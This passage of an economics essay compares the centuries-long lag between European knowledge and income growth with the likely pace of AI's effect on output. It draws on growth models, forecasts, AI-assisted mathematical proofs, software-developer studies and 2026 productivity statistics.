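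This is an attractive explanation for why earlier bursts of growth, such as Holland's, faded while Britain's did not, but it works less well for the decades when Britain pulled ahead. The table uses Broadberry and Wallis's figures for income per person from 1800 to 1870. The contributions of good and bad years add up to total growth, apart from rounding.

| Country | Growth per year | From good years | From bad years | Share of years with decline |
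|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 0.79% | +1.85 | −1.05 | 39% |
| Netherlands | 0.46% | +1.64 | −1.18 | 34% |
| Spain | 0.39% | +1.74 | −1.35 | 34% |
| Italy | 0.23% | +1.31 | −1.08 | 41% |

Bad years reduced growth in Italy by almost exactly as much as in Britain, and Spain had fewer of them than Britain did. Good years account for 0.54 of the 0.56 percentage point gap between British and Italian growth. Fewer setbacks help explain why Britain did better after 1800 than before, but not why it did better than Italy. New machines are a more natural explanation for stronger growth in good years. Broadberry and Wallis also do not directly measure how impersonal each country's rules were, so they cannot show that countries with better rules had milder setbacks.

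Bouscasse and colleagues suggest that the reorganisation of property rights after 1688, including enclosures and changes to family estates, may have been important in sustaining growth that had already begun. Their figures show productivity continuing to grow at about the same pace, which is consistent with this suggestion but equally consistent with the reforms having had no effect.

### When growth changes the rules

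Karl Marx thought that economic change drove political change. In his view, a rising class of capitalist farmers and manufacturers needed to be free of the remaining feudal restrictions, and the revolutions of the seventeenth century removed them. Productivity growth that began decades before the Civil War fits this order of events. It also fits Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson's account, in which trade came first and the new institutions then encouraged further growth.

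Knowledge could also have changed institutions. Printers helped spread the Reformation, and Henry VIII closed the monasteries after his break with the Pope. If the sale of their land later helped industry, printing raised incomes partly by changing who owned land in England. Mokyr argues that Enlightenment writers, who believed in material progress, inspired new institutions such as London's Society of Arts, founded in 1754 to reward inventors who had not taken out patents.

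This possibility makes statistical results harder to interpret. When Baten and van Zanden added limits on rulers to their equation, the estimated effect of books fell slightly. The original estimate may have been too high because it included some of the effect of institutions. Or it may have been right, because books had part of their effect by improving institutions.

Württemberg's guilds survived two centuries of compulsory schooling, which is evidence that knowledge does not reliably lead to better institutions. If it did, the lag could be the time institutions took to improve, and knowledge would have been sufficient for income to grow.

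### A cause or a label

"Institutions" is such a broad term that almost any outcome can be made to fit it. When a country with courts and a parliament grows, those institutions can be given the credit, and if growth stops, as it did in Holland, some other institution can be blamed. Bouscasse and colleagues call productivity growth "just a measure of our ignorance", and crediting whatever is left unexplained to institutions does not explain it. North and Weingast were more careful, claiming only that secure contracts were one of the necessary conditions for growth. They wrote that no definitive theory sets out the necessary and sufficient conditions.

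Theories about particular institutions can be tested. The theory that the revolution of 1688 started productivity growth implies that growth began after that date, and it is probably false. Historians can test the theory that guilds kept useful knowledge out of workshops wherever outsiders changed the rules but left people's books and skills alone. French armies, for example, abolished guilds in parts of Germany they occupied, decades before Württemberg abolished its own. If the theory is right, industry should have grown faster in those places than in similar ones that kept their guilds.

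## What the European lag implies for AI that speeds up discovery

Europeans printed books and founded academies for centuries without growing much richer, so AI that speeds up discovery might also do little for incomes at first. Set out step by step, the argument is:

1. European knowledge grew for centuries without fast growth in income.
2. Other inputs, such as skilled craftsmen, were the bottleneck.
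3. AI multiplies knowledge but not those other inputs.
4. Growth in income will therefore trail discovery.

The conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because it would hold whether the gap lasted three years or three centuries. It would also hold if income grew very fast by past standards. If AI raised a rich country's growth from 2 to 5 per cent a year, income would double in 14 years instead of 35, but it would still lag behind knowledge if knowledge grew a hundredfold in the same period.

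The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a related case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They distinguish three stages: inventing AI methods, turning them into products, and getting people to adopt those products. Each stage has its own speed limits, so they expect AI to take decades to transform the economy. In their newsletter of the same name, they add that this would hold even if AI's abilities kept advancing rapidly, because many of the limits lie outside the AI. They draw on the slow adoption of earlier technologies such as electricity, not on the centuries after Gutenberg.

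### Whether the premises fit Europe

Books and scholarship grew for centuries before European incomes grew quickly, but it is doubtful that technical knowledge did. Books on technology and agriculture multiplied only after 1750, about 50 years before incomes took off. People can direct AI at batteries or drugs from the start, so the long gap between the first printed prayer books and fast income growth is a poor guide to how soon such discoveries will raise incomes.

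There is good evidence that inputs other than knowledge were the bottleneck in the eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries. French manufacturers hired thousands of English artisans, and Holland stagnated despite its books and scientists. Nobody knows whether craftsmen were scarce or theory was not yet good enough between 1450 and 1600, when English productivity was flat. In Hansen and Prescott's model, no other input was missing, and knowledge only had to accumulate. If they are right, faster discovery would have made the takeoff happen earlier.

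The argument depends most on the claim that AI multiplies knowledge and nothing else. That claim has to be checked against each mechanism that may have delayed growth in Europe.

### Which mechanisms carry over to AI

Population growth is the easiest factor to set aside. In the Malthusian account, it absorbs income gains because people have more surviving children when incomes rise, but fertility in rich countries fell as incomes rose from the late nineteenth century. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), a study of automation and economic growth, assumes that population grows by 1 per cent a year regardless of income.

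Whether AI shortens the wait for a threshold depends on what has to build up. If it is knowledge, raising its growth from 0.5 to 5 per cent a year cuts the 460-year wait in the earlier example to 46 years. If it is industriousness, which parents pass on over generations, faster discovery may not help at all. Rich countries have already passed the thresholds in those models, since they have factories, mass schooling and research laboratories, but they may face another. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth will speed up only once machines can do the vast majority of the tasks that now hold back production.

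Feedback from practice still matters. An AI system might design a hundred pumps in an afternoon, but somebody has to build one and run it to learn which parts wear out. Narayanan argues that AI has learned what it can from the internet and now has to learn by doing, so slow adoption also slows innovation. Self-driving cars, for example, took decades. The delay should be much shorter in software and mathematics, where a computer can test most of the results.

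The comparison between AI and printing is weakest on the supply of skilled people. An eighteenth-century mechanic needed years to train a successor, and a book on mechanics could not repair an engine. Developers can copy a trained AI system, so where it can do an engineer's work, they can supply more engineering as fast as they can add computers.

Manual skill is harder to supply. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, by Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, reviews 14 tasks that make up a medical scientist's job. They roughly judge that only six require only abstract reasoning, and that just one of those six is among the five most important tasks. Several of the others involve handling samples or toxic materials. But some, such as planning a study, involve long, messy projects rather than manual work, so better AI agents could take them over without robots.

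AI also eases access to knowledge at more steps than printing did. In the invented example of the mill owners, half got past each of five steps, so 31 in 1,000 built a better wheel. Suppose AI raises the share to 90 per cent for hearing about Smeaton's experiments, getting hold of them and understanding them, but leaves it at half for trusting them and having a wheel built. Then 182 in 1,000 would build a better wheel. Most owners would still fail, about two-thirds of them because they didn't trust the experiments or couldn't get a wheel built.

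Both obstacles are smaller in mathematics, because a proof can be checked and nothing has to be built. In *A Second Industrial Enlightenment*, cpwalker cites a January 2026 *New Scientist* report on amateurs who had made progress on long-standing problems with the help of AI, which let them use techniques that had previously taken years to learn.

Institutions may be the mechanism that changes least. Air traffic controllers still work with technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the harm from failing to modernise is obvious. However quickly AI finds new drugs, they must still go through years of clinical trials. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that trials are a bottleneck but object to treating them as fixed. They ask whether computer simulation could replace part of the testing and whether regulators could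 work differently. Trials protect patients, and most guild rules had no comparable benefit, so the right reform is less obvious than it was in Württemberg.

### The arithmetic of a partial speed-up

Suppose that developing a drug takes ten years, five in the laboratory and five in trials. If AI makes the laboratory work 100 times faster, that work takes 18 days. The drug still needs a little over five years, so development is only about twice as fast.

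In general, if a share p of the work becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

The expression in brackets is the time the job now takes, as a fraction of the old time. The slow part of the job still takes 1 − p, and the fast part shrinks from p to p/s. Computer scientists call the formula Amdahl's law.

| Share of work made faster (p) | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Unlimited speed |
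|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

If AI does half the work and is already 100 times faster, making it even faster gains almost nothing. But at that same speed, extending AI from 90 to 99 per cent of the work raises the overall speed-up more than fivefold.

Computers have followed this pattern. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Charles Jones as saying that a desktop computer today has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s, but its user is nowhere near 100 million times more productive. By the formula, speeding up half the work by that much would at most double output.

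The formula understates the effect of AI in several situations:

- **AI takes over more of the work.** The share p is fixed in the formula, but it rises as AI improves.
- **The fast work replaces some of the slow work.** An engineer who can simulate a thousand designs may need to build one prototype instead of ten. If p is 0.9, s is 100 and the remaining work also halves, the speed-up is 17 instead of 9.
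- **Projects can run side by side.** The formula gives the time for one drug. With more promising candidates, and enough money and patients, companies could run ten trials at once.
- **Discoveries speed up the slow work.** AI might help design a better way to run trials, much as theory and craft began to improve each other in the eighteenth century.

It can also overstate the effect, for example if people have to spend extra time checking what the AI produces.

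A ninefold speed-up in production would raise the level of output once. Spread over 30 years, that rise would add between 7 and 8 percentage points to annual growth, and the extra growth would then stop. The same speed-up in research would raise the rate of discovery, which could raise growth for as long as discoveries continue to matter.

### Weak links

Jones and Tonetti apply similar reasoning to the whole economy. They call tasks "weak links" when a shortage of one limits production no matter how plentiful the others are. How weak the links are depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Nothing can make up for a missing task if σ is zero, but no task is indispensable if σ is 1 or more.

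They ask what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changed:

new output / old output = (1 / (1 − c))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Here c is the share of the economy's costs that went on those tasks beforehand. When σ is 0.5, the exponent is 1 and the result matches the "unlimited speed" column above. The next table uses this formula to give output as a multiple of its old level.

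| Tasks automated | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of costs) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| All cognitive work (a third) | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Almost everything (95%) | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity between tasks of 0.3, which makes perfect automation of all cognitive work worth less than a fifth of national income. At 0.75, output would more than triple. Much of the disagreement about AI and growth is therefore about the size of this elasticity, which nobody has measured well. Jones and Tonetti cite an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for the elasticity between capital and labour, and Erdil and Barnett cite one of 0.7 for American manufacturing. Neither is an estimate of the elasticity between tasks, which AI could change by making new ways of working possible.

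The history of American automation supports their emphasis on breadth. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if firms had automated no further tasks after 1950, but machines had kept improving at the tasks they already did, productivity growth up to 2023 would have been 87 per cent lower. They measured automation by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines performed in each period, a step they call "heroic". If the true rate of automation was half of ChatGPT's figure, their estimate of how much faster machines improved than workers in private business falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

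They then simulate an economy in which automation produces new ideas, which lead to more automation. If machines keep improving at their past pace, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth passes 6 per cent by 2030, approaches 10 per cent by 2040 and becomes infinite shortly before 2060. Infinite income is a sign that the model no longer applies. If people always have to do some tasks, growth eventually falls back to the rate at which people improve, which the model sets at 0.5 per cent a year.

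These figures come from a preliminary version of March 2026. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a critical blog post from July, gives 13 per cent for 2040 in the fastest scenario. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30 per cent, on the view that automation will come earlier than Jones and Tonetti allow.

The weak-link model supports a modified version of the argument from the lag, in which growth trails discovery only until machines can do the tasks that still require people. Europe before 1800 had no comparable way to end the delay, because printing more books could not produce mechanics without masters to train them.

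### Research or ordinary work

Erdil and Barnett agree that discovery alone contributes less to growth than people assume. American labour productivity grew by about 1.9 per cent a year between 1988 and 2022. They attribute about 0.2 percentage points of this to private research and development and roughly as much to public research, which together make up about a fifth of the growth. About half of the growth came from giving workers more equipment, and the rest came from sources such as better management and learning on the job.

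Erdil and Barnett's conclusion is almost the opposite of the one drawn from the lag. AI will be able to do both research and ordinary work, and the economy spends about 20 times as much on all labour as on research labour. Automating ordinary work would make the economy much larger, and it could invest the extra output in more machines. They think growth could become ten times faster than today, or more.

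Research could contribute more than the fifth of growth it accounted for in the past, because that share reflects a world in which researchers are expensive and few. Erdil and Barnett say that a technology that automated all research, and was used only for that purpose, would probably add at least a few percentage points a year to growth. This hypothetical technology is the closest parallel to the printing press in their argument, since it multiplies knowledge and changes nothing else directly, and they still expect it to more than double a rich country's growth rate.

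Other writers expect research to come first. *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, a reply to Erdil and Barnett on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the popular story as an intelligence explosion followed by an industrial one. In the first stage, AI systems improve their own software on a fixed stock of computers, and each improvement speeds up the next. Forethought, a research group, has studied how fast and how far this could go. Erdil and Barnett doubt that it would go far, because AI researchers also need computing power for experiments. They calculate that if thinking could replace experiments only as easily as capital replaces labour in manufacturing, the process would die out before software became ten times more efficient.

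In the second stage, machines build more machines. Tom Davidson's 2021 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, considers whether world output could grow by more than 30 per cent a year. The mechanism resembles the loop between population and ideas in Galor and Weil's model, but runs faster. That loop weakened once parents began to have fewer children. AI workers would restore it, because an economy can turn extra output directly into more of them. According to Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*, many growth models produce growth of 20 per cent a year or more if machines can do every task.

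Jones and Tonetti's model also gives explosive growth in that case. They disagree with Davidson mainly about how long the last tasks will take, and the European lag is little help in estimating that.

### Forecasts of capability and forecasts of growth

Two forecasts from November 2026 concern what AI will be able to do, not how fast incomes will grow. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, predicts a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. The term means AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The main evidence is an estimate by the evaluation group METR, which Lifland and colleagues take to mean that AI is already making one company's AI progress 1.7 times as fast.

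Erdil debated Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. According to Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), they disagreed mainly about the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029, which Kokotajlo puts above 50 per cent and Erdil at around 20 per cent.

The table lists these alongside forecasts of growth. The last row is from *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, Metacast's description of a 2025 interview with Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who had founded a company to automate work.

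| Source | Forecast | What it is about |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027; 35–65% chance of AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 | Capability |
| Erdil, in Patel | About 20% chance of AI better than any human expert, through an intelligence explosion, before 2029; full automation by 2040 as the median | Capability |
| Jones and Tonetti | 2.5% a year by 2075, or almost 10% by 2040 if all machines improve like computers | Growth |
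| Bayesian Investor | At least 30% a year by 2040 | Growth |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, in Metacast | An economy that doubles every year or two, or growth of about 40–100% a year | Growth |

A forecaster's view of when AI will reach a given capability doesn't determine their view of how fast the economy will grow. Erdil expects full automation much later than the AI Futures Project does, yet has predicted some of the fastest growth of anyone in the table. A forecaster could also consistently expect superhuman researchers in 2027 and slow growth for years afterwards. If AI could do all white-collar work by 2028 but no physical work, the weak-link formula would give a rise in output of anywhere from a fifth to more than threefold, depending on σ, and companies would still need time to put the AI to use.

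Narayanan and Kapoor also dispute the capability forecasts. In their first tests of whether AI agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. But Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, applies the claim that AI is a normal technology only to the period before any break with the past, such as AI that improves itself. If Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027, that period may be short.

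### What one takeoff can establish

Sustained growth began independently only once, so forecasters have only one lag to learn from. Suppose the wait between a rise in knowledge and a rise in income were random, with the same chance of ending each year. One observed wait of 350 years would then be compatible with an average wait of anything from about 95 to about 14,000 years (a 95 per cent range). Even this wide range applies to AI only if AI belongs in the same category as the printing press, which is the point in dispute.

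The lag also does little to separate rival theories, because most of them predict it. One theory might hold that discovery is always slow to raise incomes, and another that it is slow only where skilled people are scarce. These theories imply very different things about AI that can do skilled work, but both predict a long lag in Europe before 1800, because it had few skilled people. If the first theory gives the lag a probability of 90 per cent and the second 80 per cent, someone who began by thinking the theories equally likely should raise the probability of the first only from 50 to 53 per cent.

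Those who expect explosive growth face the same shortage of evidence. Some argue that growth has sped up over thousands of years as the world economy became larger, and that it will speed up again. Ben Garfinkel questioned this in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), partly because estimates of output in the distant past are unreliable. A jump in growth around 1800 could be one step in a long acceleration or a single event with its own causes.

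Narayanan and Kapoor have more cases to work with, because many technologies have spread through economies that were already growing. Factory owners, for instance, had to reorganise their factories to benefit from electricity. These cases are better evidence than the European lag for a delay of years or decades. In all of them, though, people had to do the reorganising without help from the technology itself.

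## What AI has done so far to knowledge and to output

AI has sped up some kinds of discovery far more than it has sped up the economy. In 2026 it settled problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations, while output per hour in American business grew at about its usual rate.

### Mathematics and computer science

In September an unreleased OpenAI model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, this was the second of the seven $1 million Millennium Prize Problems to be solved.

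The Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven, dates from 1859. It predicts where the zeros of a particular function lie, which determines how regularly the prime numbers are spread. Mathematicians had proved that at least 42 per cent of the zeros lie where Riemann predicted. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported in August that an unreleased version of Claude, the company's AI model, had raised the figure to 67 per cent. By October AI had proved a weaker form of the hypothesis. On 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the hypothesis itself.

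Three days later the computer scientists Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a new algorithm for finding minimum spanning trees, the cheapest way to connect every point in a network. Its running time is proportional to the size of the network. Researchers had sought such an algorithm for decades but had found only ones that rely on random choices. Scott Aaronson quoted the three in a blog post that month as saying that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". But older methods were already almost as fast, so the discovery will hardly change the cost of planning a real network.

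The Riemann proof is limited in a different way, because mathematicians know from it that the hypothesis is true but not yet why. Lind similarly knew that citrus fruit cured scurvy without knowing why. Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step (Williams 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day. Alpöge also tried to produce a readable version, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages (Romero 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). In Mokyr's terms, the proof adds to propositional knowledge but gives people little guidance for building on it.

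That may not last. Alpöge guided the search and can describe its outline. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have already worked through the October proof of the weaker form.

### More books and more code

Counting AI's output has the same weakness as counting early printed books. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) cites Reimers and Waldfogel's finding that AI tripled the number of new books released on Amazon between 2022 and 2025 while their average quality fell. The number grew by 44 per cent a year, compared with 2.5 per cent for European book output in the sixteenth century, when it grew fastest. Readers still benefited because many of the extra books each found a small audience, unlike the AI-written papers that reviewers rejected in Narayanan and Kapoor's tests.

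The path from activity to use is easier to follow in software, because programmers leave a record at every stage. Demirer and colleagues studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier, who was less likely to be using AI privately. The tools were autocomplete, which suggests code as a developer types, and two kinds of agent, one working alongside the developer and one working alone.

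The middle columns of the table give the measured increases. The last column, calculated from their model, gives the increase if AI supplied unlimited code but people did everything else.

| Stage | Autocomplete | All tools | Unlimited code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 1,630% | No limit |
| Files changed | 51% | 290% | 59% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 36% | 180% | 32% |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 11% | 150% | 20% |
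| Projects worked on | 14% | 50% | 14% |
| Releases (finished versions) | 10% | 30% | 9% |

In the model, each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human work such as testing and review:

new output / old output = (0.75 × x^(−3) + 0.25)^(−1/3)

Here x is the previous stage's output as a multiple of its old level, and 0.75 is that output's weight. The exponents come from an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between that output and human work. If x is infinite, the first term disappears and this stage's output can rise only to 0.25^(−1/3) = 1.59 times its old level. After five such stages, unlimited code raises releases by only 9 per cent.

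Agents have already passed that limit. Releases rose by 30 per cent with all the tools together, which suggests that agents also do some of the work that comes after writing the code. So the bottleneck can move as AI improves.

The elasticity of 0.25 is a rough estimate, though it is close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use for the whole economy. Demirer and colleagues fitted two parameters to five autocomplete results, and they call their model highly stylised.

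### Apps that few people use

Apple's App Store received between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, but about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 to 13,000 a month. Yet Demirer and colleagues found no increase in the total use of new apps in the first three months after release, measured by downloads or, on Apple's store, by the number of ratings.

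They conclude that the extra apps did little for consumers, even in helping them find apps that suited them better. Their main reason is that the share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from 79 to 86 per cent. This is not decisive, because if the number of launches doubled over the same period, the number of new apps with at least ten ratings still rose by a third (2 × 14 / 21 = 1.33). Some users may have found an app they preferred without using apps more in total.

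The flat totals could mean that the new apps are poor or that people take longer than three months to discover good ones. Demirer and colleagues cannot tell which. The difference matters for the lag because better AI could improve poor apps, while good apps may only need more time for people to find them.

### A company that doubled its output of code

In June 2025 a software company told its engineers to double their output with AI within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of its developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month to 44.3, and the company reached its target in the tenth month. The pull requests did not get smaller, as they would have if developers had just split the same work into more of them. The share that reversed an earlier change, a sign of faulty code,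 did not rise either.

Much of the doubling may have had other causes. When He and colleagues allowed for everything that affected all developers in the same month, AI accounted for a rise of 46 per cent. They also regard the company as an unusually favourable case because it paid for AI tools without limits. Over nine months, monthly spending on the main tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer, and spending per pull request rose more than tenfold.

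Reviewers could not keep up. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share that AI reviewed rose from 19 to 84 per cent. The low rate of reversals suggests no sudden drop in quality, but that rate would not reflect code that works now but becomes hard to maintain later.

These findings are compatible with flat app use, because He and colleagues measured how much code the company accepted, not what its customers gained. Adopting AI raised output by 44 per cent in code repositories created since 2022, but by 12 per cent in older ones, an effect too small to distinguish from chance. If older code is harder for AI to work with, firms with decades of it may have to rebuild their systems before they benefit much.

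The two studies differ on why the gains grew over time. He and colleagues found that developers gained more as they used AI more, though they could not separate this from improvements in the AI. Demirer and colleagues followed developers who had adopted Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, within three weeks of its release. The developers' output rose sharply only when a better model arrived, which suggests that the gains came from the technology rather than from practice. If that is right, part of the delay should shrink as fast as the models improve, even before people learn to use them better.

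### Paid work outside programming

The *Remote Labor Index* tests AI on freelance projects such as architectural drawings, animations and data analysis. Human judges compare the results with those of paid professionals. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best system matched or beat the professional on 15.8 per cent of projects, up from 2.5 per cent when the test first appeared.

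Epoch AI ran a similar test on its own staff's work, which includes graphic design and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models earned 65 per cent of the available marks in October. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that Anthropic's newest model averaged 82 per cent and OpenAI's 65 per cent, but none of the six models tested met Epoch's standard for an employee on any task. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, stick with their first attempt and miss the key findings.

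An 82 per cent score can therefore be worth much less than 82 per cent of an employee. If somebody has to check the whole report to find the errors, most of the saving may disappear. A model's value could also jump once it passes the standard, so a steady rise in scores would be a poor guide to when output will increase.

### A fast case and a slow one

Some discoveries change what companies do almost immediately. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that their unreleased models had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In the same statement, both companies brought forward their switch to newer standards, which the weaknesses do not affect, to the first half of 2027.

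They could act quickly because the replacement already existed. Cryptographers had spent years preparing the newer standards for a different threat, quantum computers. Only the plan changed immediately, and the switch itself will take months. The switch will prevent losses rather than produce anything new, so faster use of knowledge need not mean faster growth.

Drugs take longer to come into use. If trials last five years, as assumed earlier, a compound that AI discovered in December 2026 would not reach patients until the end of 2031.

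### Productivity statistics

American output per hour outside farming rose at an annual rate of 3.6 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, or about 0.9 per cent within the quarter, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). In manufacturing, output per hour rose at an annual rate of only 0.3 per cent.

Productivity grew 2.1 per cent over the year to that quarter, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The Productivity Institute puts average growth at 2.0 per cent from the end of 2019 to the third quarter of 2025, and Erdil and Barnett give 1.9 per cent for 1988 to 2022, so there is no sign yet of a large change.

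Quarterly figures are also unreliable at first. In March 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) put productivity growth in the last quarter of 2025 at 2.8 per cent, but Used Car News' *Productivity Increased in Q4* gives the bureau's figure as 1.8. The bureau first estimated growth in the second quarter of 2026 at 1.4 per cent, but by November the figure in 24/7 Wall St.'s *U.S. Nonfarm Productivity Jumped 3.6%, Well Above Forecasts* (2026) was 2.1.

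Revisions of this size could easily hide the effect of AI on software. Jones and Tonetti put software's share of costs at 2 per cent. If every developer released 30 per cent more software, and each release was worth as much as before, output would rise by 0.02 × 30% = 0.6 per cent. Spread over two years, that would add 0.3 percentage points a year to growth, less than half the smaller revision. The gain would be smaller if people didn't use the extra software.

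Even a clear rise in output per hour would not show that AI caused it, because output per hour also rises when firms buy more equipment of any kind or lay off their least productive workers. CME Group's summary of the statistics puts productivity growth at 3.0 per cent in 2024 and 2.2 per cent in 2025, so it slowed in the year that coding agents spread. This slowdown is poor evidence that agents made Americans less productive, and one strong quarter in 2026 is equally poor evidence that they made them more productive.

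The statistics may also miss some gains, just as early modern price indices missed tea and better watches. A person who gets free advice from an AI system instead of paying for it may be better off even though measured output falls.

### What two or three years can show

Data from a short period can rule out large effects but not small ones. Suppose annual productivity growth normally varies by about one percentage point around its average. The average of three years then has a margin of error of about 1.1 points (1.96 / √3). A rise in the underlying rate from 2 to 3 per cent could go unnoticed, but a rise to 5 per cent almost certainly would not. Growth of 2.1 per cent over the past year is therefore good evidence that AI has not yet transformed the American economy, but only weak evidence that it has had no effect.

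The length of a lag is much harder to estimate while the lag is still running. If we again assume that the wait has the same chance of ending at any time, the chance of seeing nothing in the first three years is e^(−3/T), where T is the average wait in years. That chance is 5 per cent if the average wait is one year, 74 per cent if it is ten and 94 per cent if it is fifty. Three uneventful years would therefore be strong evidence against a lag of a few months, but would barely help to distinguish a lag of a decade from one of half a century.

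The starting date of the lag is as uncertain for AI as it was for Europe. By the end of September 2026, almost four years had passed since the release of ChatGPT, but only 19 months since the first widely used coding agent. The latest productivity figures came before the November proofs, so they cannot reflect any use of those proofs.

Two or three years is long enough, however, to see where work piles up. He and colleagues saw the load on each reviewer double within months, whereas nobody recorded how many designs were waiting for a mechanic in 1700. Repeating the study of GitHub developers every year would show much sooner than national statistics could whether releases and use are catching up with code.
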